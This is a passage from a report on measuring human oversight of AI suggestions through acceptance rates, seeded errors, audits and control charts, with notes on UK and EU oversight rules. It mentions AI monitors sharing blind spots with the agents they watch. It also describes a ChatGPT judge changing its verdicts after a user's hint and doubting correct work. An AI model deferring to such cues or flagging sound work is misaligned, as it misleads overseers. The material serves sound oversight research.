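Reviewers may recognise a seed because it looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected threats from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through another object or lay on top of a purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for those projected into bags.

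Screeners at this airport spotted 88% of all projected threats. If they spotted every unrealistic one, they spotted only 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues likewise think the score overstates how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider it suitable for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well in certification tests.

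The TSA supplements projected threats with about 6,500 covert tests a year, in which people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. These tests are more realistic but far more expensive.

Telling reviewers about seeding raises a similar problem, because people who suspect a test may look more carefully than usual. Pistillo and colleagues therefore expect seeded tests to overstate how many flaws people catch in ordinary work. Keeping the programme secret avoids this at first, but reviewers who find out may resent it and start to treat real errors as tests. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that seeding happens and why, but not when.

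Seeding might also change the reviewing it is supposed to measure, just as extra displays changed how people searched in Becker and colleagues' experiments. In one experiment that used eye tracking, people with the extra displays found 76% of the rare targets in ordinary displays instead of 68%. They looked first at items that resembled the targets they had seen most often in the extra displays, but they didn't look at more items. A team that seeds only wrong doses may therefore make its reviewers better only at catching wrong doses.

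In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers search images for letters or blurred discs that stood in for tumours. Adding images with known targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers then found more of the ordinary targets but also raised more false alarms than under double reading. There was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from images without them. In a review of AI suggestions, the equivalent would be a fall in both f and h, which lowers the acceptance rate without improving the reviewers' judgment.

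Both experiments used far more seeds than a workplace would, about one image in four for Becker and colleagues and two in five for Chen and Howe. Seeding 1% of suggestions should have a smaller effect. A team can test this by seeding the work of half its reviewers, chosen at random, and comparing ordinary audit samples from the two groups.

### The Clover study

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, used seeded errors to find out whether ordinary log data can reveal careless reviewing. They built Clover, a tool that suggests one line of code at a time, and analysed how 55 students on an introductory programming course used it during a 60-minute exercise. As a check, Clover occasionally suggested a deliberately misleading line, such as one that decreased a counter the student needed to increase. Students failed the check if they accepted the line without immediately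 changing it. They didn't know about the checks in advance, and the university's ethics board had approved the deception.

The researchers compared failed checks with the tab-acceptance rate, the share of suggestions a student accepted by pressing Tab, and with dwell time, the average time a student took to respond to a suggestion. They measured task success by the number of automatic tests the finished program passed.

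| | Correlation with failed checks | Correlation with task success |
|---|---|---|
| Tab-acceptance rate | 0.73 | −0.10 |
| Dwell time | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Failed checks | – | −0.17 |

Part of the 0.73 correlation comes from how the measures are calculated, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that a high acceptance rate is a sign of carelessness. A student who accepts everything fails every check and one who accepts nothing passes them all, whether or not they read the code. The misleading lines also count towards the acceptance rate.

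In the following hypothetical example, three students in one class can't tell good lines from misleading ones, while three in another class accept misleading lines half as often as ordinary ones.

| Ordinary lines accepted | Misleading lines accepted, first class | Misleading lines accepted, second class |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 45% |

In both classes, the correlation between acceptance and failed checks is 1, although only the second class shows any judgment. Each student's discrimination, roughly the gap between the first column and the relevant one of the other two, would be the useful figure, but Hutchison and colleagues don't report it.

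The link with dwell time is less circular but much weaker. With 55 students, a correlation of −0.26 could also be due to chance. Hutchison and colleagues point out that a quick response can reflect expertise, because an experienced programmer may recognise a bad suggestion at once.

None of these measures was closely related to task success. One reason is that most students either passed all the tests or produced programs that didn't work at all, which left little variation to explain. Another is that a program can still work after a student accepts a misleading line. Students who ran their code more often tended to fail more checks, so some may have accepted lines quickly and relied on the tests to find mistakes. That can be sensible in programming, but not when approving a command that deletes files, because the mistake would be found only after the files were gone.

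### Other sources of evidence

**The reviewer's own answer.** Reviewers can record an answer before they see the suggestion, as the clinicians did in the ear study. This shows how often suggestions change their minds, and disagreements are a good place to look for errors. But it misses the system's errors when the reviewer independently gives the same wrong answer. In the earlier example, the system was right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the reviewer 80%. If their mistakes are independent, a fifth of the system's errors cause no disagreement. Answering first also takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so it is more practical for a random subset of cases.

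A second reviewer can catch errors that the first missed through inattention, but will often miss the ones that are hard for everyone. Chen and Howe cite earlier search experiments in which two people tended to miss the same targets.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors in a set of suggestions, the other finds 50, and 40 are the same. The second reviewer has found 40 of the first one's 60 errors, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all errors, the total is 50 / (2/3), or 75. Together the reviewers have found 70, so about 5 remain. This assumes the two miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the true number is higher.

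If someone later has to revert or repair accepted code, that is evidence that the suggestion was wrong. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight it received. They expect this to take more effort than the other oversight measures they recommend to companies, because it requires labelling each output and following it over time.

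Measuring accuracy by later outcomes misses errors that nobody has discovered yet, and it usually can't assess rejected suggestions, because they never took effect. New code also looks better than old code because there has been less time to find its faults. A fair comparison uses the same period for each version, for example by counting defects found within 30 days. Comparing levels of oversight is harder, because companies probably review their riskiest work most closely. That work could have more defects even if the reviews are effective.

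**Time spent.** Very short times are the most informative. Nobody can read a 300-word draft in two seconds, so a reviewer who accepts one that quickly hasn't checked it properly. Longer times are ambiguous, because the reviewer may have been reading carefully or answering the phone. Average dwell times in the Clover study ranged from under 2 seconds to 39 seconds per suggestion, and the log doesn't record what the slower students were doing. Time spent also can't be used to detect errors that reviewers miss despite reading carefully.

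An AI judge can examine every suggestion, so it may find rare errors that an audit of a few hundred would miss. But it also makes mistakes, so Luo and Gao rate a judge by a measure equivalent to h − f, where h is the share of real defects it flags and f is the share of sound cases it flags. If this difference is 0.5, the team needs about four times as many cases to measure a change in the error rate as precisely as with a perfect judge. The difference can change whenever the product, the guidelines or the judge's model changes, so people have to measure it again each time.

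An AI judge tends to miss errors that its underlying model would also make. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. Using a different model as the judge should help, since *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that the errors different models caught were surprisingly uncorrelated, though there may be errors that all of them miss.

The errors a judge misses also depend on how much it checks. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer caught a third of the seeded errors when it could look up one figure per brief, and all of them when it could look up nine.

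A judge may also doubt correct work. Lavinda gave ChatGPT a correct set of chemistry results and five altered versions. ChatGPT noticed three of the alterations when asked for an ordinary evaluation, but noticed the other two only after the user said a teaching assistant had found something wrong. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct version. Six conversations are too few to estimate error rates, but they show why a judge needs testing on both correct and faulty work. Auditors should likewise sample both the suggestions a judge approved and those it flagged.

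## When should the rate trigger a review, and what should the review do?

The trigger for a review has to be based on the system's own history, because no acceptance rate is good or bad for every system. About 30% is ordinary for code completion and 97% for permission prompts. Regulators and professional bodies don't offer a number either. Under *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), each organisation documents its own target accuracy and tolerance. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, leaves each hospital's oversight group to decide what monitoring is sufficient for each algorithm.

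Brady and colleagues also suggest using agreement with the radiologist's final report as a proxy for accuracy when nothing better is available. If the radiologist saw the AI's output before writing the report, agreement is a form of acceptance rate and has the same weaknesses.

The baseline should cover a period in which an audit found the accuracy acceptable. If reviewers were already approving everything when the baseline was set, the rate won't trigger a review as long as they keep doing so. Twenty-five days with 500 decisions each are enough to estimate a baseline of 97.4% to within about 0.3 percentage points.

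### Is the decline large enough to see?

The team first chooses the smallest fall in accuracy it would want to catch. Multiplying this by h − f gives the expected fall in the acceptance rate, which the team then compares with the rate's normal variation. If chance is the only source of variation, the standard deviation of the rate over n decisions is

√(A(1 − A)/n)

In the main example, accuracy falls from 95% to 85% and h − f is 0.116, so the acceptance rate should fall by 1.16 points, from 97.42% to 96.26%. With 500 decisions a day, the standard deviation of the daily rate is 0.71 points. The expected fall is only 1.6 times as large, so a single day's figure can't reliably show whether accuracy has fallen. Reviewers reject about 19 suggestions on an average day after the decline, but they would reject 19 or more by chance on one day in 16 before it.

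A fall is much easier to see once it reaches three standard deviations. The number of decisions this takes is

n = 9·A(1 − A) / (fall in accuracy × (h − f))²

For the main example, that is about 1,700 decisions. If reviewers told correct suggestions from incorrect ones as well as the students who had to explain their choices in Tao and colleagues' study, about 600 would be enough. The hypothetical completion tool with a 30% acceptance rate needs about 2,100, even though its users are better at telling them apart than the reviewers in the main example, because a rate near 30% varies more by chance than one near 97%.

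### A control chart for the acceptance rate

A control chart plots a figure over time between two control limits, and someone investigates when a point falls outside them. For a proportion such as the acceptance rate, the usual limits are

A ± 3·√(A(1 − A)/n)

where A is the baseline rate. In the main example, the limits are 95.3% and 99.5%. With 500 decisions a day, a point falls below the lower limit if reviewers reject 24 or more suggestions, and above the upper limit if they reject two or fewer.

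The team could also chart the results of a daily audit. Suppose auditors judge 50 randomly chosen accepted suggestions each day and never make mistakes. Wrong suggestions make up 4.4% of accepted ones at the old accuracy and 13.5% at the new one. The same formula gives an upper limit of 13.2%, so seven or more wrong suggestions out of 50 trigger an alarm.

The table compares the two charts using exact binomial probabilities. It also includes a smaller decline, to 90%. The figures for the acceptance rate include only alarms at the lower limit.

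| | Acceptance rate, 500 decisions a day | Audit, 50 accepted suggestions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 313 days | 159 days |
| Chance of an alarm per day, accuracy 85% | 13.0% | 51.8% |
| Average time to detection | 7.7 days | 1.9 days |
| Wrong suggestions accepted by then | 497 | 125 |
| Chance of an alarm per day, accuracy 90% | 3.0% | 15.5% |
| Average time to detection | 33 days | 6.5 days |
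| Wrong suggestions accepted by then | 1,425 | 279 |

With the acceptance rate alone, the team needs about eight days to notice that errors have tripled, and reviewers accept some 500 wrong suggestions in the meantime. The wait varies, lasting five days or less about half the time but more than 16 days roughly one time in ten.

Reviewers accept fewer wrong suggestions per day at 90% accuracy than at 85%, but the smaller decline takes so much longer to notice that they accept nearly three times as many in total.

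The audit is faster, even though it covers a tenth as many decisions, because the error rate it measures triples while the acceptance rate barely moves. Part of its advantage comes from allowing more false alarms. Raising the audit limit from seven wrong suggestions to eight reduces false alarms to about one every 660 days, and the audit still detects the larger decline in 2.8 days on average.

If auditors recognise only 90% of wrong suggestions and mark 2% of correct ones as wrong, as in the earlier audit example, the formula gives a limit of eight. Detection then takes 2.6 days, and false alarms come about every 117 days. The main drawback of a daily audit is the expert time it requires. At five minutes per suggestion, 50 judgments take more than four hours a day, whereas tracking the acceptance rate takes no expert time.

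The textbook rate for limits at three standard deviations is one false alarm in 370 observations, counting both the upper and lower limits. The exact rate here is one in 293. Nearly all of these false alarms occur at the lower limit, because rejections are rare and their daily number has a long upper tail. The difference grows as the daily number of decisions shrinks, so a team with little data should use exact probabilities.

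### Small declines that last

The basic chart judges each day separately. Four days with 19, 21, 15 and 22 rejections would cause no alarm, even though three of them are well above the usual 13. A cumulative-sum chart adds up such excesses. Each day the team calculates

S = yesterday's S + today's rejections − 16

and sets S to zero if the result is negative. The number 16 is roughly halfway between the average number of rejections before the decline (12.9) and after it (18.7). While accuracy is normal, most days reduce S or leave it at zero. After the decline, S tends to grow.

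If S starts at zero and the alarm sounds at 10, the four days above give values of 3, 8, 7 and 13, so the alarm comes on the fourth day. By exact calculation, this chart gives a false alarm about every 304 days, about as often as the basic chart, but it detects the fall to 85% in about 4.3 days instead of 7.7. Reviewers therefore accept about 280 wrong suggestions before the alarm instead of 497.

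The team has to choose in advance what size of decline to detect, because that determines the number to subtract. A chart tuned to a small decline reacts more slowly to a large one, so it makes sense to keep the basic chart too for sudden failures, although running both produces some additional false alarms. The cumulative chart is still slower than the daily audit.

### When days vary more than chance

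The formula for the limits assumes that each decision has the same chance of acceptance every day. Real acceptance rates also vary with the work and the people doing it. This matters most for tools that make many suggestions, where chance variation is tiny. With 100,000 suggestions a day and a rate of 30%, the limits are 0.4 points either side of the baseline. In the Copilot data, acceptance was 2.3 points higher at weekends than during working hours, so a chart with these limits would raise an alarm every weekend.

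The team can widen the limits by replacing the formula's standard deviation with the one measured from daily rates in the baseline period. If the measured figure in the main example is 1.2 points instead of 0.71, the limits become 93.8% and 101%, so the rate can never cross the upper one. If the daily rates roughly follow a bell curve, the average time to detect the fall to 85% rises from about 8 days to 48.

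Because wider limits make real changes much harder to detect, it is better to remove known causes of variation first, for example by comparing the same weekdays and the same people. Differences between reviewers cause daily variation only when their shares of the work change. For example, if one sceptical reviewer normally makes 200 of the 500 decisions, the rate will jump whenever that person is on holiday.

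Days with known faults should not count towards the measured variation. Otherwise an outage during the baseline period would widen the limits and make the next outage harder to detect.

### Separate charts for tasks and reviewers

A decline may affect only one kind of work. Brady and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital whose tool for finding brain haemorrhages becomes less accurate. Splitting the data by scanner shows that the problem is limited to one scanner and began after a software upgrade. An overall chart would have diluted this decline with normal results from the other scanners.

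Splitting the rate by what the system suggests can also help. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment process in which a manager weighs up the answers of successful candidates but rejects others with a click because an automated score was low. The overall acceptance rate would mix careful decisions with automatic ones. Separate charts for suggested rejections and approvals could show the difference.

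However, splitting the data across more charts produces more false alarms overall and leaves each chart with less data. Suppose the team in the main example splits its 500 daily decisions evenly among 20 groups, 25 each. The lower limit then corresponds to four rejections in a day. Each chart gives a false alarm on only 0.36% of days, but at least one of the 20 does so on 7% of days, or about once every two weeks. If accuracy in one group falls from 95% to 85%, its chart takes 76 days on average to raise an alarm. By then, the other 19 charts will have produced about five false alarms.

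Raising the limit from four rejections to five reduces false alarms to about one every 127 days across all 20 charts, but detecting a real decline in one group then takes about 480 days. No limit works well with so little data. The team would do better to chart only a few groups where a decline would do the most harm, combine several days into each point, or direct part of the audit at those groups. Data from the remaining groups can still help explain an alarm on the overall chart.

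### Why a high rate needs a limit too

An unusually high acceptance rate can mean that nobody is checking the suggestions. A dashboard that warns only when the rate falls would show this as an improvement, so it also needs to warn when the rate rises above an upper limit.

In the main example, if all reviewers start accepting everything, the rate goes above the upper limit on the first day. If they stop reading half of the suggestions, the chance of an alarm is 4.4% per day, so one takes 23 days on average. With fewer than about 340 decisions per point, the upper limit is above 100%, so the rate can't exceed it. A team with less data needs to combine days or rely on seeded errors.

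An upper alarm matters more when reviewers normally catch more of the errors. The reviewers in the main example reject only 3.4 of the 25 wrong suggestions they see each day, so halving the checking would remove little protection. Where reviewers catch most errors, the same change would be serious.

An acceptance rate that crosses either limit is a reason to investigate, because the rate alone doesn't show why people accept or override suggestions. Sánchez points out that a near-zero override rate may mean uncritical acceptance, but may also mean that the model is accurate, the cases are simple, the alert threshold is well tuned or the workflow leaves no chance to disagree. A high override rate can likewise come from alert fatigue instead of vigilance. Sánchez therefore proposes studying override rates alongside clinical audit and advises against using them alone to measure performance.

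### Setting the trigger by cost

Three standard deviations is only a convention. A lower threshold detects declines sooner but causes more needless reviews, so the best choice depends on how harmful a delay is compared with a needless review.

Suppose the fall from 95% to 85% happens once a year and continues until the chart detects it. During the decline, reviewers accept 43 more wrong suggestions per day than before. Each takes one hour to fix, and a needless review takes 20 hours.

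| Rejections that trigger a review | Needless reviews per year | Average days to detection | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 382 hours |
| 22 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 262 hours |
| 24 | 1.2 | 7.7 | 354 hours |
| 26 | 0.3 | 16.7 | 727 hours |

With these time estimates, the best of the four triggers is 22 rejections, slightly stricter than the conventional 24. If each accepted error loses ten hours instead of one, 20 is better. If a needless review takes 200 hours, 24 loses the least time. The time estimates and the frequency of declines will usually be rough guesses, but they are still a better basis for a trigger than the convention. False alarms also lead people to stop taking the chart seriously, which the calculation leaves out.

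Some reviews should happen even without an alarm. Brady and colleagues recommend checking a model again when its manufacturer releases a new version, because a version that performs better elsewhere may not do so on local patients. They also recommend monitoring the inputs, such as scanner models, imaging protocols and patients' ages, since changes in these are known causes of declining accuracy. They want hospitals to reconsider at least once a year whether each model needs testing. Models whose failures would be more dangerous need more frequent checks.

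### What to check, and in what order

The team should first save the relevant log entries and note which versions of the model and interface were running. It can then check the causes that are easiest to rule out, which are usually visible in the log.

1. **Logging.** The team checks for duplicated or missing events and for changes in what counts as shown or accepted. Brady and colleagues also advise tracking cases that the system failed to process, because these never reach a reviewer.
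2. **The display filter.** The team checks the number of suggestions shown. If the filter has changed, the new rate isn't comparable with the baseline.
3. **The task mix.** The team applies the old acceptance rate for each kind of task to the new mix and sees how much of the change remains.
4. **Reviewer workload.** The team looks at decisions per person, response times, staffing and new arrivals, and asks reviewers what has changed. Brady and colleagues note that staff turnover is often forgotten, though new users need training in how to work with the tool.
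5. **An audit sample.** Auditors judge suggestions from before and after the change.

Suppose reviewers reject 26 of 500 commands on one day, which is beyond the limit. The log contains four of the rejections twice, so the true count is 22 out of 496. The number of commands shown is normal for that day of the week. But commands that change files, which usually make up 20% of the total, made up 40% that day. Reviewers normally reject 6% of these commands and 1.7% of all others. At those rates, the day's mix would produce about 17 rejections, and the other five could easily be chance.

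A known cause should explain the size of the change as well as its direction. If the mix had accounted for only one or two extra rejections, the team would have had to keep looking. A mix effect could still be a problem, because the agent may make more mistakes when it changes files.

The audit comes last because it takes the most time from experts, but it is the only one of these steps that measures accuracy. In the main example, a sample of 150 accepted suggestions would contain about 7 wrong ones at the old accuracy and about 20 at the new one, a difference large enough that chance would rarely hide it. When errors could cause serious harm, the team should begin the audit immediately and check the other causes at the same time.

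After the investigation, the team may need a new baseline, for example because the work has permanently changed. It should adopt one only if the audit finds the current accuracy acceptable, because otherwise it would be treating a decline as normal.

### When to pause the system

An alarm on the acceptance chart rarely justifies a pause by itself, because it can have many harmless causes. The case for pausing is much stronger once an audit has confirmed the decline, or when a single accepted error could do irreversible damage.

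For ordinary errors, the team can decide whether to pause the system by comparing the time it saves with the time its errors waste. Suppose it saves ten minutes on each of 500 suggestions a day, or about 83 hours in total. At 85% accuracy, reviewers accept 65 wrong suggestions a day. If each wastes one hour, the system still saves more time than it wastes. If each wastes two hours, the total is 130 hours, and the team should pause the system. At the original accuracy, reviewers accept 22 wrong suggestions a day, so the system would be worth running in both cases. This calculation slightly favours a pause because it assumes that people working without the system make no mistakes.

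A pause can be partial. The team can return to the previous version, switch the system off for one kind of task, or require a second reviewer for the riskiest suggestions. In its audit toolkit, the ICO suggests preparing a fallback in advance, such as manual work or automated processing followed by a manual check, and agreeing how long the team can use it while developers fix the problem. Brady and colleagues want each institution to decide beforehand who is told about a failure, what happens next and how the department works while the cause is unknown.

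A control chart is also of little use unless a named person reads it and has the authority to order a review or pause the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors aggregate results and can retrain or redesign the system. A radiologist who corrects one report at a time may never notice a gradual decline, and an analyst who does notice it may have no power to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

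### Why override quotas backfire

A manager worried about automatic approval might require reviewers to reject at least 5% of suggestions. In the main example, this would raise rejections from about 13 a day to 25. If reviewers choose the extra 12 at random from the suggestions they would have accepted, they catch one more error every two days and reject more than 11 correct suggestions every day. They would do better if they already had doubts about particular suggestions, but a quota doesn't make them better at finding errors.

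A quota also makes the acceptance rate useless as a signal. If reviewers reject exactly 5% of suggestions regardless of quality, the rate stays at 95% even when accuracy falls.

A cap on overrides is at least as harmful, because it discourages people from rejecting suggestions they believe are wrong. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, reviewers need the authority to override the system and the confidence that they won't be penalised for doing so. It adds that policies and training can't create this confidence without a supportive culture. Seeded errors and audits, if there are enough of them, are a fairer way to judge individual reviewers, because they show whether a decision was right.

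### What the UK regulator asks

UK data protection law gives the acceptance rate some legal importance when an AI system helps make significant decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a benefit. The law restricts solely automated decisions, and a decision may still count as solely automated if a person merely approves the system's output. Accepting a line of code isn't normally a significant decision about a person.

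In its guidance on individual rights, written before the law changed in 2025, the ICO says that analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject the system's output is a key part of risk monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't breach the rules on its own, but the organisation should be able to show that reviewers checked the output. When results go beyond target levels, the ICO expects a swift assessment and, if necessary, action such as a temporary increase in human scrutiny. If solely automated decisions contain grave or frequent mistakes, that action may include suspending the system.

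The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published on 31 March, explains how the regulator reads this. The reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point when it can still change,
- be able to influence the outcome,
- have the authority to alter it,
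- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and
- take the relevant information into account.

This applies to every decision. The draft states that ad hoc spot checks aren't sufficient because they would leave some decisions unchecked. An organisation can therefore use an audit sample to measure how well its reviewers work, but not to replace them. It should also record how the human was involved. A log containing only "accept" or "reject" would be weak evidence of this.

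The audit toolkit is more practical. It recommends that organisations plan the sampling method and sample size for accuracy tests, log overrides with the reasons for them, report test results to senior management and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also proposes "mystery shopping", a seeded test in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

The details may still change. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, and a statutory code of practice is not expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming on 9 November. It also reports that the ICO is gathering evidence on AI agents and sees human approval for high-risk actions as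 an emerging way to manage them.

### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and medicine. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, monitor their operation, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article doesn't set an acceptance, override or error rate that would count as adequate oversight.

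Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since doctors who had been taught about AI were still misled by its errors in the trial that Sánchez cites. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act focuses on providers, the companies that develop the systems, and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn users about automation bias, but the hospital or employer that uses the system decides how many cases each reviewer must handle per hour.

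These obligations don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI built into products already subject to EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The second group includes most medical devices with AI, according to Sánchez. The amendment didn't change the text of Article 14, as the annotated copy in *Article 14* confirms.
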